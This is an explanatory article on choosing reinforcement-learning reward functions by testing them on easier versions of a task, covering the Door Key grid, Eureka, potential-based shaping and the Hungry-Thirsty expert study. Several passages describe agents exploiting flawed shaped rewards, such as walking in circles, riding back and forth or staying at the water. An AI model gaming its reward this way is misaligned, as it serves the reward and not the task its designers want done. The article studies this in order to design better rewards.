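# Selecting reward functions by success on easier versions of a task

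## What does it mean to select a reward on an easier version of a task?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Somebody has to write the formula that calculates the reward. An agent can master a task with one formula but learn nothing, or the wrong thing, with another that looks just as sensible.

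Designers therefore often write several formulas, train an agent on each, and keep the one whose agent does best. This doesn't work on very hard tasks, because every agent fails and there is no best one. Designers can instead compare the formulas on an easier version of the task and use the winner on the hard one. This helps only if the formula that wins on the easier version is also a good one for the hard task, which isn't guaranteed.

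### A key, a door and a goal

Farama Foundation's *Door Key* describes a small grid world, also called Door Key, in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green square. The agent can turn left or right, step forward, pick something up and open a door. It sees only a patch of seven by seven cells. An episode, or attempt, ends when the agent reaches the green square or runs out of steps. The reward for success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so an agent that uses half the allowed steps gets 0.55. The reward for failure is 0.

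The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it sees into a choice of action, and learning means changing the policy. The algorithm tries to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards in an episode with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.82 if it is 20 steps ahead and about 0.13 if it is 200 steps ahead.

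The task metric is the true measure of success, which in Door Key is whether the agent got to the green square. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that such metrics are often sparse (1 for success, 0 for everything else) and hard to learn from. A new agent moves more or less at random, so on a large grid it will almost never fetch the key, open the door and find the goal by luck. It gets zero after zero and has nothing to learn from.

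Designers use a shaped reward in place of the task metric, or add it on top, to give the agent more frequent signal, starting well before its first success. Shaped rewards typically include bonuses for milestones, such as 0.2 for picking up the key, an example from *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained agents on an 8×8 Door Key grid for 3,000 episodes each. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal succeeded in 2.3% of their last hundred episodes, averaged over ten runs, while agents given a hand-written shaped reward succeeded in all of their last hundred.

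Shaping can also teach an agent the wrong behavior. For the same grid, a language model wrote a reward that gave 0.02 for every step forward. Fifty such steps add up to 1 point before discounting, which is more than the agent ever gets for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. It still scored well on the shaped reward, which is why designers judge agents by the task metric instead.

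### The selection loop

Most shaped rewards come out of tinkering. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% of them had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The systematic form of the tinkering is a loop:

1. Write N candidates, meaning N different shaped rewards for the same task.
2. Train a fresh agent on each candidate, with the same learning algorithm, the same settings and the same amount of practice.
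3. Score every trained agent by the task metric.
4. Keep the candidate whose agent scored highest, or revise it and go back to step 1.

In symbols, the designer is looking for

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R} F(A_M(R))$$

where R is a candidate, M is the environment without any reward, A_M(R) is the policy that comes out of training in M on R, and F is the task metric. The formula makes one thing plain that is easy to forget. F never scores a reward directly. It scores an agent that one particular algorithm produced from that reward, in one particular environment, and nobody knows the score until the training is over.

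*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version of the loop in which a language model writes the candidates. Earlier automated searches mostly adjusted the numbers inside a reward template supplied by a person. In Eureka, GPT-4 read the source code of a simulated robot environment and wrote sixteen reward functions as Python programs. The system trained an agent on each, picked the one whose agent scored highest, and gave that program back to GPT-4 with a log of how each term of the reward had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote sixteen variations on it. Each search ran for five rounds and produced eighty candidates. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

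Recent work still uses this loop and mostly changes how the next candidates are generated. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges all the candidates so far in a tree and uses their scores to decide which branch to extend. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) let a language-model agent keep the whole history of trials as files, look up whatever it finds useful and write the next batch. They want to save time, since they report that evaluating a single candidate on robotics tasks takes hours and a full search takes hundreds of hours. The loop can also run without a language model. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search over the twelve numerical parameters of a reward, once with an evolutionary algorithm and once by drawing settings at random.

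### When every candidate scores zero

Step 4 works only if at least one agent sometimes succeeds. If all N agents score zero, every candidate ties for the highest score. Eureka replaces the best reward so far only when a new one scores strictly higher, so a round of zeros leaves the best reward unchanged, and the program that goes back to the language model is an arbitrary pick. The training log still contains some information about what the agents were doing, but the scores don't.

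Scores just above zero are hardly better for choosing a reward. Wang and colleagues tried a harder grid, BlockedUnlockPickup, in which the agent must move a ball, fetch a key, open a door and pick up a box. Hand-written rewards got 0.8% success. Rewards from a language model got 0.7% on the first attempt and 0.6% after revision, while agents with no shaping, or with a general bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, scored zero. Each figure averages ten runs of a hundred episodes, so the three nonzero scores differ by only one or two successes in a thousand episodes, which is noise and no basis for choosing the hand-written reward.

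Gao and colleagues ran into the same problem. They write that on complex control tasks, early candidates often score close to zero, so the scores don't show which ones have potential. They therefore have the language model estimate how likely each reward is to produce an expert-level agent, and they add that estimate when choosing where to search next. This separates the tied candidates, but it relies on the model's opinion of the reward where the loop would normally use a measurement. The designer can't use the agents' training returns instead, because each candidate reward has its own scale and an agent can get a high return while failing the task, as the one that walked in circles did.

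Two candidate rewards can both score zero on a task even when one trains a better agent than the other. Suppose a task has three stages, and the agent from candidate A gets through each stage with probability 0.1, while the agent from candidate B does so with probability 0.2. Their chances of finishing are 0.1³ and 0.2³, or 0.1% and 0.8%, so in a test of a hundred episodes A's agent will score zero about 90% of the time and B's about 45% of the time. If the task is cut down to one stage and the skill per stage stays the same, the two agents succeed in roughly ten and twenty episodes out of a hundred, and the designer can see a difference. An easier version raises the success rates of some candidates enough for the task metric to separate them.

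(There is an obvious objection here: if every candidate fails on the hard task, what use is the best of them? The answer is that a trial can be much shorter than the final run. In Wang and colleagues' procedure a trial lasts 500 episodes and the final training 3,000. A reward that shows nothing in the trial may still work with six times the practice, and the designer wants to spend that practice on the right one.)

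### Ways of making a task easier

From here on, the target task is the hard task on which the agent is finally meant to succeed, and an easier version is any simplified form of it on which some candidates do succeed. There are quite a few ways to simplify:

- Shrink the space. Door Key comes in four ready-made sizes, from 5×5 to 16×16. The agents that managed 2.3% on the 8×8 grid with no shaping managed 99.8% on the 5×5. For comparing rewards that may be too easy, since candidates can tie at the top as well.
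- Shorten the path. Wang and colleagues also tested a grid with six rooms in a row, where the best result was 0.5%. Two rooms would do for a comparison.
- Start the agent nearer the goal, for instance at the locked door with the key already in hand.
- Remove objects. Without the ball, the four-part task above becomes a three-part one that MiniGrid offers as UnlockPickup, and there the hand-written rewards reached 18.9%.
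- Loosen the success test. For a simulated arm that has to reach a point, Wang and colleagues count success when the tip ends up less than 0.05 from the target. A designer could accept 0.2 while comparing candidates.
- Clean up the physics, with the same friction in every episode, sensors that have no noise and motors that respond at once.
- Leave out hazards and temptations. One of the MiniGrid tasks is to cross a room with lava in it, and the easier version is the same room with a plain floor. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) the missing item was an action that reset the agent's internal needs for free. It was absent during the search, and the experimenters added it afterwards.

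Making a task easier usually changes several things about it at once. A smaller grid also has shorter paths, and an agent that starts at the door never has to deal with the key. Two easier versions with the same success rate may therefore leave out quite different parts of the target task.

### Selecting there and training there

Designers also simplify tasks to train the agent on them. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, describe how common this is in robotics. Engineers adjust the starting positions, goals and simulated dynamics, and they end an episode early once the robot has plainly failed. These adjustments can affect results as much as the reward does. For a simulated hand that manipulates an object, Park and colleagues measured a score of 38,777 with all the usual adjustments in place. The score fell to 0 when they removed the shaped reward, and also when they removed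 only the early cut-off.

A designer who selects a reward on an easier version of a task discards the agents trained there and keeps only the reward function that did best. A new agent then learns the target task from scratch using that reward function. In training on an easier version, by contrast, the same agent continues to the target task and keeps what it has learned.

Eureka's best-known demonstration, a simulated hand that spins a pen, mixes the two. Ma and colleagues first searched for a reward on the simpler task of turning the pen to random positions and trained an agent there. They then continued training the same agent, with the same reward, on the full spinning sequence, and it learned to spin the pen many times in a row. An agent that started from scratch on the spinning task with a Eureka reward never completed one cycle. The agent's earlier practice was therefore essential,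 and the demonstration is poor evidence that a reward from an easier task is enough by itself. (Easier practice can also get a language model off a zero score, as Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found when they added easier problems to its training set. That, too, is training.)

### Ranking transfer

Park and colleagues reasonably accept heavy simplification during training because, in their account of the design process, the final score always comes from the original environment. If a simplified environment differs too much from the real task, the agent does badly in that final test and the engineer drops the simplification. Selecting a reward on an easier version of the task removes this protection, because the scores used to choose between candidate rewards also come from the simplified environment. The designer instead assumes ranking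 transfer, which means that the candidates keep their order, or at least that the best one stays the best, when the task changes from the easier version to the target.

Booth and colleagues call the combination of algorithm, settings and environment a learning context. A candidate reward's score is specific to the context in which the agent trained, and an easier version of the task is a different context even if the designer changes only the size of the grid.

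The assumption comes in three strengths, which the table illustrates with invented success rates for four candidates. The second column shows their success rates on the easier version, and each column to its right shows one possible set of results on the target.

| Candidate | Easier version | Target, whole order kept | Target, winner kept | Target, winner good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
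| B | 70% | 45% | 5% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| D | 10% | 5% | 45% | 20% |

If the whole order carries over, every comparison between two candidates comes out the same way on both versions. If only the winner carries over, A is still the right choice, but the rest of the ranking is unreliable, so B may be a poor fallback. In the last column, A is no longer the best candidate but is still good enough, meaning that it reaches a level the designer can accept or comes within some margin of the best.

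The last condition can hold even if another reward would do better, but unlike the other two, it requires the agent to succeed on the target. If four rewards had success rates of 90, 70, 40 and 10% on the easier version and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1% on the target, the ranking would carry over perfectly and the designer would have made the right choice, but the agent would still nearly always fail. Whether a ranking carries over at all depends on whether the behaviour that a reward favours is still right on the target and whether an agent can still learn it there.

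How much of the easier version's ranking must hold on the full task depends on how the search uses it. Someone who compares a few rewards once and picks the top one only needs that reward to be good enough. Eureka builds each round on the previous round's winner, so a reward that wins the first round for the wrong reason shapes later candidates. RF-Agent relies on the scores even more, because it uses them throughout its search tree to allocate trials, and it may never return to a good candidate that ranks near the bottom on the easier version.

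## What would have to hold for the ranking to carry over?

Let $M_E(r)$ be the score on the task metric that an agent reaches, on average over many training runs, when it trains with reward r on the easier version. Let $M_H(r)$ be the same average on the target. (In the formula for the selection loop, M was the environment. From here on it is a score.) The whole order carries over if every pair of candidates satisfies

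$$M_E(r_1) > M_E(r_2) \;\Rightarrow\; M_H(r_1) > M_H(r_2)$$

so that $M_H$ rises with $M_E$ across the candidates. The size of the gaps doesn't matter. For a designer who only uses the winner, $\hat r$, what counts is the loss from trusting the easier version:

$$\max_r M_H(r) - M_H(\hat r)$$

Choosing a reward function on the easier task loses no performance on the full task if the winner is also the best there, and little if it is close to the best. Simplifying a task doesn't guarantee either condition. Whether they hold depends on why each reward function gets the score it does.

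### Validity and learnability

A reward can fail in two ways. The behaviour that collects the most reward may be the wrong behaviour, or it may be the right behaviour but the agent never finds it. To separate the two, imagine a perfect learner that always finds the behaviour with the highest return. Let $V_X(r)$ be its score on the task metric on version X, and let $D_X(r)$ be the shortfall of the real agent. Then, by definition,

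$$M_X(r) = V_X(r) - D_X(r)$$

The reward is valid on X if $V_X(r)$ is the highest value the task metric can reach. It is learnable on X by this agent with this amount of practice if $D_X(r)$ is small.

Validity can change between versions. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a paper of the same name, gives the example of a bicycle on a short path to a goal. Every step costs 1 and reaching the goal pays 100. To hurry the agent along, the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back costs 1, so the agent gains 1 every time it goes forward and back. (Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998. They rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.)

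The harm the bonus does depends on episode length. Suppose the goal is three steps away, so riding straight there earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106. Riding back and forth earns 25 in a 50-step episode and 500 in a 1,000-step episode. The problem would not appear in an easier version with 50-step episodes, but on a target task with 1,000-step episodes, a capable agent would ride back and forth until time ran out.

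Learnability can change even if validity doesn't. Wang and colleagues' agents trained without shaping nearly always succeeded on the 5×5 grid and almost never on the 8×8. A reward for reaching the goal is valid on both grids, so the whole drop is shortfall.

The shortfall can also be negative. An agent that trains too briefly to discover the trick with the bicycle may ride to the goal instead. The flawed reward then scores better with a weak learner than with a strong one, and more training on the target would make the result worse.

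Booth and colleagues measured validity by itself in a small grid world. They used value iteration, which calculates the best behaviour from a complete description of the environment, with no trial and error. They ran it on the sparse task metric and on each reward, and called a reward valid if both resulting behaviours did equally well on the task metric over 100 episodes. More than half of the rewards that experts wrote for this grid failed the test in at least one layout. Value iteration needs a world small enough to list every state, so designers can often run this check on the easier version but rarely on the target.

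### Shaping that keeps the best behaviour the same

One family of shaped rewards is valid on every version of a task on which the original reward is valid. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, keep the original reward and add the term

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s is the state before action a and s′ the state after it. The potential Φ is a number that the designer assigns to each state, usually a guess at how promising the state is. (F is an added reward here and no longer the task metric.) Over n steps, the added terms contribute

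$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = [\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The last one vanishes if the designer gives final states a potential of zero or, in a task without end, because γⁿ shrinks towards zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking, and an agent that comes close to the optimum under the shaped reward is equally close under the original.

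With the bicycle, the designer can make the potential rise by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward still gains 3, but a step back now loses 3, so going back and forth earns nothing and uses up two steps. A bonus for picking up a key works the same way. If holding the key has a potential of 0.2 and γ is 0.99, the agent gains 0.198 for picking it up, loses 0.002 for each further step with it, and loses 0.2 for putting it down, so it can't come out ahead by picking the key up repeatedly.

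(Step limits need some care. If time runs out while the agent is in a state with a high potential, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't vanish, and ending up in such a state becomes worth something in itself.)

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward except rescaling may make a bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Many bonuses in use aren't based on a potential, so they may be harmless on the easier version and harmful on a version with a different layout or longer episodes. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that curiosity bonuses often change which policies are optimal, and that earlier work on potentials didn't cover many of them because they are complex functions that change during training.

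If every candidate consists of the task metric plus a potential term, they are all valid on both versions, and the ranking depends only on how fast an agent learns from each. The proof doesn't guarantee that this order stays the same across versions. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) makes the general point that countless rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour, but the choice among them strongly affects how quickly an agent learns it.

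The ranking could reverse between two of the grids that Ng and colleagues used. In one, the agent only has to walk to the opposite corner, and the potential is based on the distance to that corner. In the other, the agent must first collect four numbered flags in order, and the potential is based on how many it has collected. Suppose a designer tries both potentials on the grid without flags. The distance potential guides every step, while the flag potential is the same everywhere and doesn't help. On the grid with flags, the distance potential rewards the agent for moving towards the final corner before it has collected anything, so the flag potential will probably work better. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), a bad potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because it doesn't change the optimal policy.

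The ideal potential of a state is the highest return the agent can get from there, which Klassen notes would make learning easy. Those values are unknown for an unsolved task, but an agent can learn approximate ones on an easier task. *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Narvekar and Stone, 2018) uses the value function from each easier task, which is the agent's estimate of the return it can expect, as a potential for the target task, and adds the potentials together if there are several. This is a safer use of an easier task than choosing a reward function by its results there. If the values are wrong for the target task, the agent learns more slowly, but the best behaviour in that task stays the same.

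### The best reward depends on the agent and its world

An agent that will never reach the optimal policy gains little from a guarantee about it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the best reward by its results instead. They start from a particular agent A and a distribution P of environments in which it has to do well, and look for

$$r^* = \arg\max_r\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}\,[M_w(r)]$$

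where w is an environment drawn from P and $M_w(r)$ is the score of agent A after it learns there with reward r. (They call the measure of success fitness, since they have evolution in mind as the designer.) The best reward may look quite unlike the task metric, because it also has to make up for the agent's weaknesses.

An experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* gives an extreme case. An agent searches three dead-end corridors for a worm that it can't see until it stands on the same square, and after each meal a new worm appears elsewhere. The agent plans its route with a model that wrongly assumes it can see everything relevant. When rewarded only for eating, it got stuck and ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate about 60. The agent ate about 409 with the best reward they found, which gave most of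 its weight to actions the agent hadn't tried recently. The reward for eating is valid, since it is the task metric, but this agent can't use it.

Adding a potential to the reward wouldn't have helped the agent. It is equivalent to changing the agent's initial guesses about the value of its actions, a result Singh and colleagues credit to Wiewiora, and learning gradually erases those guesses. This agent needs a reason to keep exploring for its whole life. A designer who considers only potential-based candidates in order to ensure validity may therefore exclude the reward that works best.

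On this view, selecting on an easier version means solving the maximisation for a P that contains only the easier version. The designer wants the solution for a P that contains the target, and nothing in the definition connects the two. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) frames the problem in the same way. It includes both the environment and the learning algorithm in the definition of a reward design problem, so changing the environment changes the problem.

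Different problems can still have similar answers. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 rewards for an agent that must open boxes and quickly eat the food inside. In one condition there was food throughout the agent's life, and in the other only in the second half. While the agent was hungry, the best reward for the first condition gave 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half-open, and the best reward for the second gave −0.01. But the second reward gave −0.05 at all other hungry moments, so both made opening a box better than leaving it shut. The useful idea was the same and the numbers weren't. (That the numbers differ doesn't prove that either reward would do badly in the other condition.)

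Booth and colleagues turn this dependence into a definition of overfitting. Let D be a range of learning contexts and D₁ a sample of them on which the designer tries out rewards. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

$$M_{D_1}(r_1) > M_{D_1}(r_2) \quad\text{and}\quad M_D(r_1) < M_D(r_2)$$

where each M is an average over the contexts in question. They adapted this from supervised learning, where a model overfits if it beats another on the training data and loses to it on the wider population. Here the rewards take the place of the models, and the contexts take the place of the data. A learning context includes the environment, so D₁ can be the easier version, and a winner that loses on the target is overfit if the target has enough weight in D. Their own computer experiments changed the algorithm and its settings, and the rankings before and after were mostly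 unrelated.

The definition of overfitting is broad because the rival r₂ can be any reward function and a lead of any size counts. A reward can therefore be overfit and still be usable. A designer with sixteen candidates only cares whether one of the other fifteen would have been much better on the target.

### Rejecting bad rewards and ranking good ones

The best argument for using an easier version is that it can reject broken rewards, even if it can't put the working ones in the right order. Many candidates are broken. A reward function may have the wrong sign and reward the agent for moving away from the goal, or it may read the wrong state variable and track the height of a robot's gripper instead of the object. Faults like these hurt performance on a small task as well as on a large one.

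Ruling out broken reward functions could help a lot on its own. If twelve of sixteen candidates are broken on both versions, a designer who picks at random has a 25% chance of getting a working one. If testing on the easier version identifies all twelve, a random pick from the remaining four always works, although the designer still doesn't know which of the four is best.

Experiments by Singh, Lewis and Barto fit this argument. They tested 3,240 rewards in a grid world where the agent has to eat but can't do so while thirsty. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward gave a lower value to being hungry and thirsty than to being only hungry, so the sign of this difference mattered a great deal. The best size for the difference was 0.04, and results were good only in a narrow range around it. On a simplified task, it is easier to check the sign than to determine the size to two decimal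 places.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tuned a reward for each of two worlds, then tested each reward in the other world. In one world, the agent couldn't tell two squares of a dark room apart, and in the other, a fan blew it off course. Both rewards led the agent to avoid places where it predicted badly. In the windy world, the agent got 0.0782 worms per step with the dark-room reward, compared with 0.0806 with the reward tuned there and 0.0335 with a reward only for eating. The windy-world reward worked almost as well in the dark room as the one tuned there. These results are encouraging, but neither world was a simplified version of the other, both had the same sort of obstacle, and Sorg and colleagues call the result small and preliminary.

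A weakness in the argument is that a low rank on the easier version doesn't always mean a reward is broken. Some rewards help only where exploration is hard. On a task the agent can solve without them, they don't help and may distract it, so they rank below simpler rewards and the designer discards them.

Sorg and colleagues showed the effect in another experiment, in which they put an agent in the three corridors with a visible worm and let it plan between 0 and 9 steps ahead. Reaching the worm never took more than 8 steps of planning, so an agent that planned at least that far did as well as possible with a reward for eating alone. An agent that planned 0 steps ahead moved at random whatever its reward. For agents that planned an intermediate number of steps, a bonus for actions they hadn't tried recently helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and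 colleagues changed the agent and kept the task the same, but shorter corridors should have a similar effect to more planning, since they also put the worm within reach of the agent's planning. A designer who compared rewards in the shorter corridors would see no use for the bonus.

Very easy tasks can also hide broken rewards. If an agent finds the goal quickly by chance, a small bonus with the wrong sign may never hurt the score noticeably. An easier version can help identify bad rewards only if it is still hard enough for the reward to affect how well the agent does.

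Both the argument and the reply are predictions about whether the ranking carries over, and testing them requires training the same candidates on both versions of the task. In ordinary use, a designer is more likely to discover that they kept a broken reward than that they rejected a good one, because the broken reward will fail on the target, where the designer can see it, while the rejected reward is never tried there.

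## How can a reward that works on a small version fail on a large one?

Most shaped rewards combine several terms, such as one for success, one for staying out of trouble and one for moving the right way, and the agent tries to maximise their sum. The size of the task affects how often the agent receives each reward. On a small layout, it reaches the goal quickly, and the reward for success makes up most of the sum. On a larger one, it takes many more steps to get there, so the smaller rewards add up. The behaviour that earns the most can then change even though the formula is the same.

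### Food in one corner and water in another

The clearest evidence comes from a grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, which Booth and colleagues adapted from the hunger-and-thirst world of Singh, Lewis and Barto. There is food in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the moves. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. The rules are short:

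- The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten.
- It can eat only at the food, and only while it isn't thirsty.
- At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. To do well, the agent has to drink, walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty, then walk back to the water and repeat. A reward for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

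Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour each to train the best agent they could. The participants chose the reward, the learning algorithm and its settings, and those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a $10 bonus. All of them counted as experts, which only required having passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth, and most were PhD students. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 97% of them used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task metric.

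Each time a participant trained a new agent, the program put the food and water in random corners and left them there for that agent's lifetime. The reward had to work for every placement. The first twelve participants struggled with a 6×6 grid, so Booth and colleagues gave the other eighteen a 4×4 grid. They checked each submitted reward by value iteration, which calculates the best behaviour exactly. The table shows how many rewards were valid with the food and water in adjacent corners and in opposite corners.

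| Grid | Participants | Shortest distance | Valid, adjacent corners | Longest distance | Valid, opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 18 | 3 steps | 15 (83%) | 9 steps | 10 (56%) |
| 6×6 | 12 | 5 steps | 10 (83%) | 16 steps | 4 (33%) |
| Both | 30 | | 25 (83%) | | 14 (47%) |

The drop from 83% to 47% isn't a matter of agents failing to learn, because value iteration doesn't involve any learning. With the food far from the water, the behaviour that earned the most reward was the wrong behaviour. The drop was steeper on the larger grid, where the longest distance is 16 steps, which fits the idea that distance is to blame. (Different people worked on the two grids and the groups were small, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

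If a designer had used adjacent corners as the easier version and opposite corners as the target, the easier version would have rejected 5 of the 30 rewards. At most 14 of the other 25 were valid on the target, so at least 11 broken rewards would have passed. A random pick from the 25 that passed would have been valid at most 56% of the time, compared with 47% for a random pick from all 30. This small gain weakens the case for using an easier version to reject broken rewards. However, these were final submissions from people who had already thrown out their worst ideas, so the same test would probably catch more broken rewards among unfiltered candidates.

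The participants were in a similar position. Of the twelve ways to place food and water in different corners, eight put them in adjacent corners. An expert who trained a single agent on a reward therefore had a two-in-three chance of seeing it only in an adjacent-corner layout.

### A reward that stops working at about six steps

One participant, P23, wrote this reward:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
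|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The reward function looks reasonable because it gives the worst condition the lowest reward, the best condition the highest, and the other two something in between. Booth and colleagues found that it was valid with the food and water in adjacent corners but not in opposite corners. In the opposite-corner layout, the agent gets the most reward by standing at the water and drinking, which keeps it hungry but not thirsty.

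A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, shows why the distance matters. It compares two behaviours, commuting between water and food and staying at the water. Let D be the number of steps between the two places, and let each round trip start just after a drink. The agent gets thirsty after 10 steps on average, since the chance is 0.1 at each step. The probability that it reaches the food before that happens is

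$$q = 0.9^D$$

If the agent gets thirsty on the way to the food, it turns round at once, because it couldn't eat anyway. It then has to walk back as many steps as it has come. If it gets thirsty at the food, it has to walk back D steps. On average the walk back takes

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{D-1} = 10(1-q)$$

steps. One more step goes on the drink, so the average trip lasts 10 + 10(1 − q) + 1 = 21 − 10q steps. The next table splits the trip into its parts and adds up what P23's reward pays for each.

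| Part of the trip | Average steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, not thirsty | 9(1 − q) | 0.5 | 4.5 − 4.5q |
| Getting thirsty on the way | 1 − q | −0.05 | −0.05 + 0.05q |
| Eating, not thirsty | 9q | 1.0 | 9q |
| Getting thirsty while eating | q | 0.5 | 0.5q |
| Walking back thirsty | 10(1 − q) | −0.05 | −0.5 + 0.5q |
| Drinking | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column adds up to 4.45 + 5.55q. Over many trips, commuting therefore earns, per step,

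$$\frac{4.45 + 5.55q}{21 - 10q}$$

Staying at the water earns 0.5 per step if a drink always leaves the agent not thirsty, as the table assumes. If the agent can get thirsty again on the very step on which it drinks, staying earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.445. Distance doesn't come into either figure, whereas commuting gets worse as D grows:

| Distance D | Reward per step for commuting | Share of steps not hungry when commuting | Highest safe payment for "hungry, not thirsty" |
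|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.62 | 53% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 39% | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 29% | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 23% | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 10% | 0.12 |

Commuting clearly earns more reward than staying at 3 steps, but clearly less at 9. The switch comes somewhere between 5 and 7 steps, depending on which figure for staying is right. At 9 steps, a commuting agent would still be fed on about 45 of the 200 steps, while an agent that stays at the water never eats and so scores zero on the task metric.

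The model leaves out the 200-step limit and covers only two behaviours, whereas value iteration covers all of them. It also leaves out discounting. Booth and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for the task metric and each expert's own γ for that expert's reward. If the rough calculation uses γ = 0.99 and assumes that drinks always work, the switch still falls between 5 and 6 steps. With γ = 0.5, the agent does better at the water even if the food is only 3 steps away, because the meal comes too late to count for much.

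The last column of the table is the most useful one for a designer who has to choose between rewards. It keeps P23's other three numbers and gives the highest payment for being hungry but not thirsty at which commuting still beats staying. Writing b for that payment, the condition is

$$b < \frac{10.05q - 0.55}{11 - q}$$

Among candidates that differ only in b, one with b = 0.8 fails at both 3 and 9 steps, so a test on the easier version would rule it out. One with b = 0.2 works at both distances. Every candidate with b between 0.32 and 0.66 works at 3 steps but fails at 9, so the easier test would miss these more moderate mistakes. P23's value of 0.5 is in the middle of that range.

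A reward with b = 0.2 passes at 9 steps but fails at 16. Even b = 0 fails beyond about 27 steps, because the agent loses 0.05 for every step it walks thirsty and meals become too rare to make up for it. The task metric gives nothing at the water and something for every meal, so by that measure commuting is the right choice at any distance.

Like all the good rewards in Singh, Lewis and Barto, P23's reward gives a lower value to being hungry and thirsty than to being only hungry. But the gap between the two values is too large, at 0.55 compared with 0.04 in their best reward.

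Booth and colleagues recorded what participants said as they worked, which helps explain how such rewards come about. Of the experts, 83% set the numbers by ranking how good each condition is in itself, and only 30% ever remarked that rewards add up over time. P25, for example, reasoned that having neither need is best, having both is worst, and thirst is worse than hunger. The resulting reward gave −1 for both needs, 0.3 for hunger only, −0.35 for thirst only and 1 for neither. Under this reward, the best behaviour was to drink for ever. In the rough model, commuting with P25's reward earns 0.32 per step at a distance of 3, hardly more than the 0.3 for staying, and −0.08 at a distance of 9.

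Some participants noticed this problem. P5 saw that the agent keeps receiving a large penalty for being hungry and thirsty until it gets back to the water. In the model, the agent receives that penalty about 3 times per trip at a distance of 3 and nearly 7 times at a distance of 9. P23 also noticed the problem at some point in the session, and said that with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food".

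(A valid reward could still be a bad choice. P20 tried a reward with which a standard algorithm kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode on average, then submitted one whose numbers were mostly much larger. With that reward, the same algorithm managed about 0.2 steps per episode. This is a failure of learnability and has nothing to do with distance.)

### Dead ends

Distance to the goal is one of the most common parts of shaped rewards, and designers usually measure it in a straight line because that is easy to calculate. This is a good guide in an open room, where moving closer is always right, but in a maze the agent sometimes has to move away from the goal to reach it. In Hungry-Thirsty, for example, the agent has to go around walls, so opposite corners of the 4×4 grid can be 9 steps apart instead of 6.

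A small invented example shows what happens to a reward that charges the agent its current distance from the goal at every step. The agent stands at the end of a dead end, one square from the goal, with a wall in between. To get round the wall, it has to back out until it is m squares away and then approach by another path. On the way it pays 2, 3 and so on up to m, then m − 1 and so on down to 0, which adds up to

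$$m^2 - 1$$

If it stays where it is, it pays 1 per step. The detour is therefore worth making only if the episode has more than m² − 1 steps left. For m = 3 that means more than 8 steps, for m = 10 more than 99, and for m = 20 more than 399. A maze that is twice as large in every direction needs episodes about four times as long for the reward to remain valid. (A bonus for reaching the goal helps, but a bonus of 10 lowers the figure of 99 only to 89.)

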